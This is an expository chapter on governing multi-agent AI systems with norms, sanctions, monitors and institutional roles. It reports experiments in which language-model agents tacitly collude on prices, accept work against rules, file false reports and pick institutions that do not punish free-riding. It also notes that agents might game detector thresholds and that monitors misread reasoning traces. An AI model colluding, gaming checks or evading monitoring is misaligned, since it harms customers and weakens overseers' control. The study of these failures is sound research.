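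Under a traditional legal maxim, a later general rule does not repeal an earlier specific one, so the agent could buy the compressor. But the director may have meant "every purchase" literally, perhaps because agents had been overusing the exception. If the university's finance office had issued the June rule, priority would also count against the permission. The system therefore needs either a ranking of the criteria or a person to decide when they conflict.

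The buying agent can be cautious and ask for approval. This complies with both rules, because the January rule permits the agent to skip approval but does not require it to. Asking stops being a good solution if nobody answers and the samples begin to thaw.

### How well language models read norms

*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories and 30 four-panel comic strips based on them. The stories covered five familiar norms, such as knocking before entering and not littering. Each norm had six stories, which varied in whether a character followed or broke the norm and in how bystanders responded. The models answered eight questions about each story, including what the norm was and whether anyone had violated it.

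They answered 95.33% of the questions correctly for text and 83.58% for images. GPT-4o did best, with 98.75% for text and 92.5% for images. The hardest stories involved a metanorm, which is a norm about enforcing norms. In these stories, a character also scolded bystanders for failing to scold the offender. Median accuracy on them was 75%, compared with 95.8% on the other stories about violations. The test shows that even these older models could recognise well-known norms in simple scenes. It did not cover permissions or the rules of a particular institution, which a buying agent mostly has to deal with.

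Words such as "must" can also mislead a model about whether a sentence states a norm. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) took everyday sentences that express no duty, such as one about a parent adding protein powder to a daughter's shake, and inserted "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". They then asked models whether each sentence was deontic. GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones. Across six models, the figures for the altered sentences ranged from 54% to 98%. The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 90%, but only two of the six models exceeded that level in this comparison.

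People react to these words too, though less strongly. When 100 participants rated how far such sentences implied an obligation, "must" raised the average from 1.90 to 3.33 out of 5, while GPT-4o's rating rose from 0.10 to 4.90. A second set of sentences described duties that come with a role, such as a laboratory technician keeping samples sealed until testing. GPT-4o recognised 6% of these duties without a modal word and 99% with one.

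Part of this effect may come from the word "deontic" in the question, since it can describe a sentence's wording, and a sentence containing "must" arguably qualifies. When Park and colleagues instead asked whether a sentence mandated compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models almost never answered yes for the everyday sentences, with or without the added words. The added words also made little difference in 110 stories about conflicts, such as one about a volunteer who has promised to help at a food bank but has to leave town for a family emergency. So the bias seems to affect how models label sentences more than how they judge what someone has to do.

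Giving the models four labelled examples and asking them to explain their reasoning reduced the average share of everyday sentences they judged obligatory from 88% to 28%. A designer can also lower the risk by storing the modality in its own field and not using "must" for advice. If a prompt says that an agent "must" be friendly and "must" get approval, the wording doesn't make clear which instruction is the binding rule.

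Models can also identify a norm correctly but reason from it incorrectly. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a classic puzzle in which the solver chooses which cards to turn over to check a rule. In one example, the rule obliges a guard to unlock a door if it is sunny. Only the cards "sunny" and "guard leaving" could reveal a violation, and three of nine models chose those two. Three others chose "sunny" and "guard unlocking". An auditor who checked the laboratory's approved orders and ignored the unapproved ones would make the same mistake. The paper presents this as a sample error, so it doesn't indicate how often models fail overall.

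Ozeki and colleagues tested simpler steps with 640 problems in deontic logic. The models mostly followed valid patterns, but even the best ones were often inconsistent. For example, they might accept that whatever is obligatory is permitted but reject the equivalent statement that whatever is not permitted is not obligatory.

Long, detailed rules are harder still for models to apply. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks in which a model must apply legal or policy rules to the facts of a case. On the hard subset, the best results were 44.4% for numerical tax questions and a macro-F1 score of 46.6 for housing law (macro-F1 averages performance across the possible answers, with a maximum of 100). The benchmark also lets models translate the rules and facts into Prolog, a logic programming language. Running the program then produces an answer and a trace that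 people can inspect.

These tests all consist of questions about norms, whereas *NormGym* measures whether an agent follows a norm while pursuing its own goals. The agent joins a simulated community as a newcomer and has 200 steps to discover one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to leave by. It then has to complete new tasks without violating the norm. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, at 55.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 44.0%, which rose to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm.

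Most of its difficulty therefore lay in discovering the norm. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly concluded that agents had to keep more than six squares away from members of other groups. It kept believing this while other agents made 173 moves that broke the supposed rule without penalty, and changed its mind only after it was penalized for one of its own moves. This is a strong reason to state norms explicitly wherever someone can put them into words.

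Even a stated norm did not guarantee compliance. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded every time with norms about where agents may go, but only 84.8% of the time with procedural norms, some of which required one act before another. The laboratory's approval rule also requires acts in a set order.

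## Monitoring, sanctions and hard limits

An agent can understand a norm and still break it, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with some of the procedural norms in *NormGym*. A designer who wants to do more than state the rule can either make the system block the forbidden act, which is called regimentation, or leave the act possible, detect it and attach a consequence. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) describes this choice as an architectural decision.

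### Three ways to give a norm effect

Telling the agent the rule takes the least effort, and Bădică and colleagues observe that language-model systems rely on such guidance more than on punishment. An instruction works if the agent interprets it correctly and gives it enough weight against its other goals. Instructions suit rules that need judgment, because a language model can consider whether the laboratory has a good reason to accept two quotes instead of three. But if the agent misreads the instruction or puts profit first, nothing stops it from breaking the rule, and people may not notice.

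Regimentation needs a checkpoint that every instance of the act has to pass, and a condition that software can test there. The laboratory's payment system could refuse any order above 5,000 euros that has no authorisation on record. The rule would then hold whatever the buying agent's motives, unless the agent finds a way round the checkpoint, such as a supplier that accepts orders on credit. But a hard limit also blocks purchases that everyone would want, for example when a freezer fails at night and the approving agent is offline. It is also poorly suited to rules with exceptions like "unless there is a good reason". The laboratory could ask a language model to judge the reasons, but the limit would then be only as reliable as that model.

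Sanctions leave room for justified exceptions, but they need more machinery. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, list three requirements. Monitoring has to detect the act from observable signals, adjudication has to decide whether it was a violation, and enforcement has to impose a penalty that changes what the agent stands to gain. (Who is entitled to impose it depends on institutional roles.)

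Some violations are hard to detect. Suppose the laboratory forbids the buying agent to show one supplier's quote to another. The agent can still leak the price by telling the second supplier that it would "need to go below 6,900 euros", and a monitor that searches for copied documents will miss this. A hard limit may work better than monitoring here. The laboratory could use a separate agent for each supplier and give neither agent access to the other's quotes, but it could then no longer use one offer to negotiate a lower price from the other supplier.

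*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) argues that a penalty can also lead agents to treat a rule as optional and break it whenever they are willing to accept the penalty. If agents comply only where someone would notice a violation, it adds, compliance across a system depends on the system's weakest means of detection. It recommends making conduct impossible if later enforcement can't reliably control it. For the laboratory, that would favour a hard limit on payments it can't recover and sanctions for mistakes it can correct.

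### A market where breaking the rule pays

The most direct comparison of a written rule with an enforced one dates from January 2026. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, a companion to the paper above, put language-model agents in charge of two competing firms. The firms played a repeated Cournot game, named after the economist who described this kind of competition in 1838. Each firm decides how much of two products to make, up to 100 units a round in total, and the price of each product falls as the firms' combined output Q rises:

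P = α − Q/β

The agents could not talk to each other. Each saw the last 30 rounds of prices, quantities, market shares and profits, and kept notes on its plans and insights.

The firms can collude without communicating if they divide the market, each making one product and leaving the other to its rival. The experiment replicated a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, in which α was 100 and β was 2. In the asymmetric version, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If both firms compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. The price of each product is then about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If they divide the market in the most profitable way, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product, the price rises to 70, and each earns 1,800. Each firm therefore earns about 356 more a round by colluding, while customers get fewer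 goods at a higher price.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion in two ways. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares for a product. In the example, it is 0.54 under competition and 1 when a single firm sells the product. The coefficient of variation (CV) measures how unevenly a firm spreads its output over the two products. The researchers compared both measures with their values in the competitive equilibrium and assigned each run a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). An HHI more than 80% above the competitive level was enough for tier 4. Complete division of the market in the example would reach that tier, because it raises the HHI by 86%.

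### The three regimes

In the ungoverned regime, the agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit and no rule against collusion. The "constitutional" regime added a notice to the prompt that prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output to raise prices. The notice warned that the firms' decisions "may be monitored", but violations had no consequences.

The institutional regime's detector was an ordinary program that checked the public market record for four signals: firms changing output in the same direction at once, unusually rigid quantities, high concentration and specialisation. A second program then applied escalating sanctions to offending firms. A warning cost nothing. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Suspension, the most severe sanction, was a hard limit because it set a firm's output to zero for a fixed period, such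 as five rounds.

Firms could also move back down the ladder. Warnings and suspensions expired, and a firm that recovered for two consecutive rounds earned a credit it could use to lower its fine by one level. Firms got no relief while the HHI stayed above 0.65. In every round, each firm received a notice with its own status, the other firm's status, any penalties and advice on how to recover.

The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both firms ran on the same model in three of the six configurations and on different models in the other three. Each configuration had 15 runs per regime, so each regime had 90 runs in total.

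### The deterrence condition

The institution rests on an old idea from economics. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) traces it to Gary Becker, who argued in 1968 that rational actors comply when the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit of a violation. Let π_N be a firm's profit when it competes and π_C its profit when it colludes. If the institution catches a colluding firm with probability p and the sanction then costs S, the firm can expect to earn π_C − pS. Competing is at least as good if:

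π_N ≥ π_C − pS

Rearranging gives the deterrence condition, where Δπ is the gain from violation:

pS ≥ π_C − π_N = Δπ

With the gain of 356 from the example, a sanction that follows half of all violations must cost a firm at least 712 to deter them. If only one violation in ten is sanctioned, the sanction must cost at least 3,560, or about two rounds of a colluding firm's entire profit. The lowest fine, 35% of 1,800 (630), deters collusion only if the probability of paying it is at least 56%. For the highest fine, a probability of 20% is enough. However, the first step on the ladder is a warning without a fine, so a firm that plans to stop once warned has little to fear at first.

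False alarms weaken the incentive to compete. If the detector also penalises firms that compete, with probability f, they lose fS on average, and the condition becomes (p − f)S ≥ Δπ. With p at 60%, the sanction has to be at least 593 if there are no false alarms and at least 889 if f is 20%, in which case firms that compete are still sanctioned 20% of the time.

The condition assumes that the agent knows or can learn the odds and the penalty, and that it acts on them. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* contrasts Becker's account with Tom Tyler's, in which people obey the law mainly because they consider the authority behind it legitimate. If language-model agents behave more like the people Tyler describes, their compliance may depend as much on who issues a rule as on the size of the fine.

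### What happened

The table gives the mean collusion tier for each configuration, starting with the configuration whose mean was lowest under the institution. It then gives the mean for all runs and the share of runs with severe collusion.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
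| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| All 90 runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe collusion (tier 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The prohibition made little difference on average. It seemed to help Grok-4 Fast and worsen GPT-5 Mini, but with 15 runs per cell, some of this may be chance. The institution lowered the mean tier in all six configurations. A test that treats each configuration as one observation gives p = 0.031, the lowest value it can give with six observations.

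The institution reduced collusion without eliminating it, and no run in any regime reached tier 0. It took action in 81 of its 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In those 81 runs, the first sanction took effect at around round 5. The institution seems to have corrected collusion more than it deterred it, since a threat that worked from the start would have produced few fines.

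### What the experiment cannot separate

The institutional regime added both fines and notices, so the comparison doesn't show which of them changed the agents' behaviour. Besides announcing penalties, the notices gave firms feedback and advice. One listed a firm's current penalty (100% of its profits), the amount it had paid so far ($3,028.20) and the condition for relief (two clean rounds), and included the advice to "diversify across commodities". The written prohibition was the same in every round and gave no such feedback. Testing notices without fines, and fines without notices, would have helped to separate the two effects.

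Two later experiments come closer to doing so, with conflicting results. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) gave each agent in a pair a piece of code to check for bugs, then had it accept or reject its partner's work. Agents were allowed to accept work only after seeing the complete log, but the logs were always too long for the message channel. A correct verdict earned 10 points, so the agents learned to accept work without the log. Cahyono then deducted 10 points for each such acceptance, so a correct one earned no net points. GPT-6-Luna pairs still broke the rule together in 66% of episodes, compared with 83% without the penalty. The rate hardly changed for the other two models.

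Adding an audit message that named the violation cut GPT-6-Luna's rate to 19%. The rates for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell only to 82% and 86%. An agent may learn very little from a fine alone because, as *Reading the Room* (2026) points out, sanctions often don't indicate which rule the offender broke.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, found the opposite pattern in a market where two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set prices. On an index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price, the agents scored 0.569 without regulation under the prompt that produced higher prices. A warning that the market was monitored reduced the score to 0.242. A hidden penalty, which the agents could notice only through lower profits, reduced it to 0.080. Each combination of prompt and treatment had only seven runs.

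The difference may come from how much the agents could learn. Garra's agents played 300 rounds with a penalty that grew with the overcharge, so they could gradually learn that lower prices were more profitable. Cahyono's agents had only four episodes after the penalty began. A laboratory whose buying agent places a few large orders a year is closer to Cahyono's case, so it would help to say what each penalty is for.

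Cahyono also found a remedy that needed no penalty. Once the channel could carry complete logs, the colluding agents accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work. A designer should therefore check that agents can obey the rule before increasing a fine.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' measure of success is also a problem, because the tiers measure concentration and specialisation, the same two things the detector looked for. An agent could learn to spread its output just enough to satisfy the detector while still keeping prices high. In the worked example, an HHI of 0.65 is low enough for relief but 21% above the competitive level, which counts as moderate collusion on the tier scale. The researchers acknowledge that agents might game fixed thresholds. Total profits did fall by 16% compared with the ungoverned regime, but the fines accounted for part of that fall.

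Collusion is also unusually easy with only two firms. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient agents, 11% with four and 3% with five. The weak effect of the written prohibition may also be specific to the 2025 models. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that the only effect of instructions against collusion on a small DeepSeek model was irrational pricing, but that they worked better with GPT-5.4. Fines set by a second language model had little effect on the DeepSeek agents, so enforcement does not always work better than instruction.

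### When agents enforce norms on each other

A central detector can watch a market with two firms, but larger systems may have to rely on agents to report each other. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested peer reporting in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbots and a fishery. Half of the agents were "bad". In one set of tests, the bad agents ran on models trained on unrelated harmful data, such as bad advice. When the system removed every reported agent, the bad agents filed false reports against competitors. In two of the three simulations, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones.

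The most robust of five designs gave more weight to reliable reporters. An agent with v valid and f false reports had the reputation:

ρ = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Every agent starts with a reputation of 0.67. With k = 3, one false report lowers this to 0.33 and a second to 0.17, while one valid report raises a new agent's reputation only to 0.75. This design came first or second in 11 of 12 settings. A laboratory that invites suppliers' agents to report each other for rigging quotes would need similar protection against false reports.

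Gupta, Zhong and colleagues let agents make the norms as well in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, a study from the AAMAS 2026 conference on multi-agent systems. Groups of agents fished in a shared lake where the stock regrew slowly or quickly. The agents began with altruistic, selfish or mixed attitudes. They had no formula linking their fishing effort to their long-term results, so they had to learn from what happened. After each round, they could punish another agent at some loss to themselves. They also proposed rules in plain language and voted on them. A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved or 50 rounds had passed.

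The main comparison used seven models. With three of them, the researchers also removed the vote, the information about other agents' success, or both. Groups with neither survived for 16.2 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 across all conditions. Groups that voted but could not learn from others' success lasted 27.1 rounds, and those that started out selfish lasted 38.2. The benefit depended on the model, as vote-only groups running on GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds.

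A shared rule in plain language seems to have helped the fishing agents, although the written prohibition in the Cournot market did not. Different incentives probably explain this. Every agent loses if the lake collapses, so a rule that coordinates their fishing benefits them all. The two firms both gain by ignoring the prohibition, and the customers who lose have no say in what the firms do.

The lake study provides less evidence about punishment. Gupta and colleagues removed punishment only in a preliminary simulation with simple rule-based agents, where cooperation declined faster without it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's final contributions to a common fund by about twelve tokens but slightly reduced those of language-model agents. Agents that contributed more also received more punishment. Designers therefore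 can't assume peer punishment will work among agents as it does among people.

Agents may also avoid enforcement if they have the choice. *PAVE* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents chose between an institution that punished free-riders and one that did not. GPT-4o agents joined the one with punishment and cooperated, while agents built on reasoning models chose the one without punishment and exploited it.

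### Accountability: explaining and repairing

Fining an agent for a late order doesn't deliver the order or reveal why it was late. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) discusses a broader process in which one agent has to answer to another. The first agent gives an account of what it did. The other questions that account and then reaches a judgment, which may include a sanction. The judgment can also require the first agent to correct the failure, compensate for the harm or change its practice to prevent a repeat.

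In a fictional example, a robot delivers supplies late after an earthquake, and the condition of the wounded worsens. When questioned, the robot explains that it gave way to a rescue robot and then met an obstacle missing from its map. It had not requested a new map because a norm allowed this only if the old one was at least a day out of date, and its map was two hours old. The human operator lowers the limit to one hour and sends a drone with the urgent supplies. A fine would have punished the robot for following a bad rule. The operator is also held accountable. The operator orders maintenance postponed so that the mapping drones can fly more often, which later causes several of them to fail, and a supervisor finds that the operator never consulted a technician.

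An explanation is useful only if someone can check it. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, researchers altered a model's internal activations to make it compete or collude. Its behaviour ranged from almost fully competitive to strongly collusive, but another model that read its written reasoning estimated the probability of collusion at 32–34% throughout.

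Agents therefore need to keep evidence before anyone asks for it. Cranefield and Oren note that an agent may have to decide during a task what information to store in case it must later give an account. If the buying agent orders with only two quotes because a third supplier refused to bid, it should save the refusal with the order so that the laboratory can check that the exception applied without relying on the agent's word.

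## Institutional roles and authority

The operator could shorten the limit on map requests because the operator's position carried the power to change that rule. The earthquake robot did not have that power, however good its reasons. Similarly, the laboratory's buying agent cannot approve its own order by writing "approved" on it.

### How an act gains official effect

The philosopher John Searle explained such differences with rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". King (2016), in *Governing Governance*, gives the example of a piece of paper with certain European Union symbols, which counts as money in the European Union. X is a physical fact. Y is an institutional fact, which holds only because an institution recognises it. The laboratory's rule might read:

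*The message "approve order 17" counts as authorisation of order 17 if its sender occupies the approver role and the order is pending.*

The approval norm requires the buying agent to get authorisation, and this counts-as rule defines what qualifies as authorisation. Without the rule, nobody could tell whether the agent had complied.

In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot put this idea into logic. In their notation, as Governatori and Rotolo explain in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, EᵢA means that agent i brings it about that A, and ⇒ₛ means "counts as, in institution s". An agent's institutional power then has this form:

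EᵢA ⇒ₛ EᵢB

The formula means that when agent i brings about A, this counts in institution s as i bringing about B. For the approving agent, A is sending the message and B is authorising the order. No such formula holds for the buying agent, so its message is at best an attempt to authorise the order. The logic also has an operator for attempts, which may fail.

Counts-as rules have exceptions. At an auction, raising a hand counts as a bid, but not if the person is also scratching their head. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*, handle this with defeasible logic. A conclusion holds if some rule supports it and every rule against it either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule. The laboratory could write:

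r₁: i sends approval of o, i is an approver, o is pending ⇒ o is authorised

r₂: i sends approval of o, i requested o ⇒ o is not authorised

r₂ > r₁

When the approving agent approves a colleague's centrifuge, only r₁ applies, so the order is authorised. If the approving agent requested the centrifuge itself, both rules apply and r₂ overrides r₁. If the buying agent sends the message, r₁ does not apply and nothing supports the conclusion that the order is authorised. A program can compute all the conclusions in time proportional to the size of the rule set, so it is practical to check even a long rulebook.

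One agent can also act for another. Governatori and Rotolo's *A Computational Framework for Non-Monotonic Agency, Institutionalised Power and Multi-Agent Systems* gives a rule by which agent i's raised hand counts as agent j's bid if i proclaims that j is making the offer. The rule does not require j to have appointed i. A laboratory would want to add that requirement, so that a deputy's approval counts only if the approver has named that deputy and the period of cover has not ended.

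Institutional facts depend on rules, so even a complete log of events may not be enough to establish them. Gurney (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated a market in which 16 planning programs and 16 exact copies of them handled 64 route-planning tasks. Under one institution, each copy was a new supplier that earned its own payments. Under another, it was extra capacity that the original owner licensed out for payment. Under a third, it was a successor that shared its source's duties. The routes, results and completion times were identical in all three runs, but the owners, duties and payments differed. The laboratory would face the same problem if its software started a second copy of the approving agent. The copy would have the same model and persona, but it could authorise orders only if the laboratory's rules gave it the role.

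### Ability, permission and power

An agent may have the ability to perform an act, permission to perform it, the power to give it official effect, or almost any combination of these. In *Artificial Institutions*, Fornara, Viganò and colleagues illustrate the difference between permission and power with a car owner whose spouse has forbidden them to sell it. The owner still has the power to sell, so if they do, the buyer gets the car, but the owner has broken a commitment. Conversely, any member of a society can say "The meeting is open", but only the president can open the meeting by saying so.

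The laboratory's agents could be in any of these positions:

| Act | Able? | Permitted? | Has the power? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The buying agent writes "approved" on its own order | Yes | No | No | No authorisation, and a violation |
| The buying agent comments that the price looks fair | Yes | Yes | No | A comment without official effect |
| The approving agent authorises an order after the finance office has told it to stop spending | Yes | No | Yes | A valid authorisation, and a violation |
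| The approving agent tries to authorise an order while the message system is down | No | Yes | Yes | No authorisation until the message gets through |

In the case shown in the third row, the laboratory could instead remove the approving agent's power during a spending freeze, as r₂ does for the agent's own requests. A forbidden approval would then be void, but a supplier that had relied on it would be left with an invalid order through no fault of its own. If the approval stays valid, the supplier can trust it and the laboratory can deal with the agent separately, for example by sanctioning it. Voiding an approval works best when outsiders can easily check the reason.

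Fornara and colleagues use a separate kind of rule for each part of this. A convention states which message performs an act, an authorisation states which role can perform it and under what conditions, and norms state whether the agent may. In a simplified form of their notation, the laboratory's first two rules would be:

Message(declare, sender, buyer, authorise(order)) = authorise(order)

Auth(approver, authorise(order), order is pending)

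Specifying who can approve separately from how they approve makes changes easier. The laboratory can appoint a second approver without changing the message format. The act of approval also has to be public, in the sense that the relevant agents learn of it, so an approval written only in the approving agent's private notes has no effect.

### The laboratory as a MOISE+ organisation

A role usually combines powers with duties and a place among other roles. MOISE+ is a model for specifying these. *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) traces it to an earlier model, MOISE, in which Hannoun and colleagues treated an organisation as a set of rules that constrain its agents. Hübner and colleagues then developed MOISE+, which describes the organisation's structure and its work separately and connects them through obligations and permissions. *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing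 Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Soulé, Jamont and colleagues, 2025) concisely defines these three parts.

The structural part defines roles, which can inherit from more general roles. Groups define which roles belong together and how many agents may fill each one. Links between roles determine whether agents in one role know of agents in another (acquaintance), can exchange messages with them (communication) or have authority over them (authority). The structural part also lists which roles the same agent may hold together.

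The functional part breaks an overall goal into a tree of smaller goals, with plans that specify whether agents should achieve these in sequence, in parallel or by choosing one. A mission is a set of goals that an agent takes on as a unit. The designer can also set how many agents each mission needs and which missions agents should prefer.

The laboratory could fill in these two parts as follows:

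| Part | The laboratory's specification |
|---|---|
| Roles | Buyer and approver, which both inherit from "laboratory agent"; supplier |
| Groups | Purchasing: one approver and one to three buyers. Tender: one buyer and one to five suppliers |
| Acquaintance | The approver knows of the suppliers |
| Communication | Buyer with approver; buyer with suppliers |
| Authority | Approver over buyer |
| Compatible roles | None, so no agent can be both buyer and approver |
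| Overall goal | The laboratory has the equipment it needs |
| Plan | In sequence: collect quotes (in parallel), choose an offer, review the order, place the order, deliver the goods |
| Missions | Sourcing: collect quotes, choose an offer, place the order. Review: review the order. Supply: give a quote, deliver the goods |

The approver knows of the suppliers but has no communication link with them, so it can see who is bidding and the suppliers cannot lobby it. The ban on showing one supplier's quote to another can apply to the "laboratory agent" role, and the buyer and the approver then both inherit it.

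The third part, the deontic specification, ties roles to missions. Each entry names a role, a mission and a time constraint, and states whether the role has an obligation or only a permission:

obligation(buyer, sourcing, any time)

obligation(approver, review, working days)

permission(supplier, supply, until the tender closes)

A supplier may therefore decline to bid, but the approver must not ignore an order. No entry names an individual agent, so a new approving agent takes over the duty to review pending orders without a change to the specification. *An Investigation of the Advantages of Organization-Centered Multi-Agent Systems* (2010) likewise describes designers creating the organisation first and agents then having to follow it.

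Human positions can create duties too. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that overseeing an autonomous agent carries a forward-looking obligation. Before the agent starts, the overseer has to set rules, limits and conditions for handing back a case, then later inspect the results and improve the rules. In their example, a research-group leader has an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour. If she checked every message first, she would lose the benefit of the agent, so most of her duty falls before and after its work. They also distinguish carrying out a role from having the title. An approving agent that accepts every order unread neglects its duty, although its approvals still take effect.

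The MOISE+ specification leaves two gaps in the example. The authority link does not specify which message from the approver authorises an order, so the laboratory still needs its counts-as rule. The plan also sends every order for review, including those below 5,000 euros. The designer could add a choice between reviewing an order and skipping the review, but completing either branch of a choice is enough in a MOISE+ plan, so the threshold has to stay in the approval norm.

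Soulé and colleagues used MOISE+ to train agents by trial and error. They represented a role as a set of expected actions with a "hardness" between 0 and 1. At 1, the agent can choose only from those actions, and at lower values it sometimes has a free choice. They could also add a penalty for stepping outside the role, so a designer could enforce a role with a hard limit, a sanction or something in between. Agents behaved as their roles required in all four test environments. Part of this result follows from the method, because an agent cannot act outside its role when the hardness is 1.

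### Electronic institutions

An electronic institution is software that mediates between agents and enforces an organisation's rules, since agents may not follow rules just because they are written down. *Communicating Open Systems*, by d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, explains the design with a Spanish fish market, where sellers deliver fish, buyers register and bid at auction, and both settle their payments. Each activity is a scene, which is like a meeting with its own protocol. A network of scenes determines where an agent can go next, so a buyer must register before joining the auction. The protocols refer to roles rather than named agents, which lets the market run several auctions at once with different buyers.

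Agents in an electronic institution can interact only through messages, and the protocol defines which messages are admissible at each point. The laboratory could have one scene for quotes, one for approval and one for ordering. An order for a 7,200-euro centrifuge would then go through the approval scene like this:

1. The buying agent sends a request for approval. The runtime (the software that runs the institution) looks up the agent's role, checks that the protocol admits a request at this point, delivers the message and records the order as pending.
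2. The protocol now admits only "approve" or "reject", and only from an approver. If the buying agent sends "approve", the runtime refuses the message.
3. The approving agent sends "approve". The runtime records the authorisation and lets the buying agent move to the ordering scene.

This turns the counts-as rule into a hard limit. In Fornara and colleagues' scheme, the buying agent's "approve" could reach other agents but have no effect. Here it reaches none of them, which is safer if they run on language models that might treat it as a valid approval.

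The runtime also keeps a record of what has happened. d'Inverno and colleagues point out that an agent's actions continue to have consequences in the institution even if the agent has forgotten them. They had older kinds of agent in mind, but the feature suits language models well because these retain nothing between calls. Agents still decide for themselves when to speak, what to say and which scenes to join, and a language model can make those decisions.

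The runtime cannot verify physical events because it receives only messages about them. If a supplier reports that it has delivered the centrifuge, the protocol can check that the supplier was entitled to send that report at that point, but someone still has to check that the centrifuge is in the laboratory.

### Rules for changing the rules

An institution also needs a way to decide which attempts to change its rules succeed. King does this with counts-as rules that modify other rules. For example, a government's vote for a change counts as enacting it. Lawyers call rules of this kind secondary rules. The laboratory might have this one:

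*A signed notice from the director counts as a change to the approval threshold.*

The director can change the threshold to 3,000 euros by announcing it, but the buying agent can't change it to 10,000 this way, even if other agents believe the announcement.

Such rules are hard to reason about because one change can affect whether the next is valid. Suppose the director issues two notices on Monday. One requires the finance office to countersign all later changes, and the other lowers the threshold. Both are valid if the threshold notice takes effect first, but if it takes effect second, it is void until the finance office signs. If the record shows only the date of each notice, no one can tell from it which threshold applies on Tuesday.

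In King's framework, a higher-level institution can also place abstract requirements on the rules of a lower one, as a human rights charter does with national laws. For example, a university could require all its laboratories to have a second party check large purchases. A program can then test whether a laboratory's rules comply. If they do not, it searches for the smallest set of additions, deletions and modifications that would make them comply, so that the result stays close to what the laboratory intended.

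The chain of rules about rules has to stop somewhere. According to *MOS-2* (2015), agents in MOISE can change their roles, add a new role or create an obligation while the system is running, but only by a logic that the designers fixed in advance and the agents cannot change. A laboratory would probably want a similar arrangement, in which a person decides who may appoint approvers.

### Role labels in language-model teams

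Teams of language-model agents also have roles, but these mostly divide up the work. Developers using CrewAI, a toolkit for building such teams, name agents "researcher", "writer" or "coder", give them tools and set the order of tasks (Ruan 2026, *Governance by Design*). ChatDev assigns fixed software engineering roles to agents that work through a project stage by stage (Dochkina 2026, *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*). The order of tasks and the choice of tools constrain the agents because the harness enforces them, but the role name is usually just text in a prompt.

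In some systems, an agent's role affects what information it can access or how its behavior is checked. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) describes a team of seven agents whose access to information varies by role. The Composer writes documents from several sources, and later agents independently check the documents' facts and arguments. *Maat* (2026) uses fixed rules to check whether agents stay within their declared roles, but it reports only limited public tests of that check.

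The best-known evidence on how often agents step outside their roles comes from MAST, a classification of failures in language-model teams. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, which was built from recorded runs of seven systems. The latest version covers 1,642 runs. Disobeying a role accounted for only 1.5% of the failures. In one example from ChatDev, the agent acting as chief product officer ended a discussion without the chief executive. When the researchers gave the chief executive the final say, ChatDev's success rate rose by 9.4%. Cemri and colleagues attribute the failures more to system design than to the models.

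The 1.5% figure covers only cases where an agent disobeys what its role description specifies, so it does not show that roles cause little trouble. If nobody has stated who may end a discussion or approve a purchase, an agent that does so without authority may not be counted. The ChatDev repair fits this reading, since it settled whose message could close the discussion. This is a counts-as rule, though it was not described as one. *Maat* also warns that MAST's percentages differ between revisions, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

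The agents in the systems behind MAST were also unusually closely connected, because they shared a workspace and a central coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that have private information and separate principals (the parties they act for). These failures include a more severe counterpart of role disobedience. The laboratory's purchase is such a case, since the supplier's agent acts for another company and has no reason to respect the laboratory's job titles.

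### Who can actually bring an outcome about?

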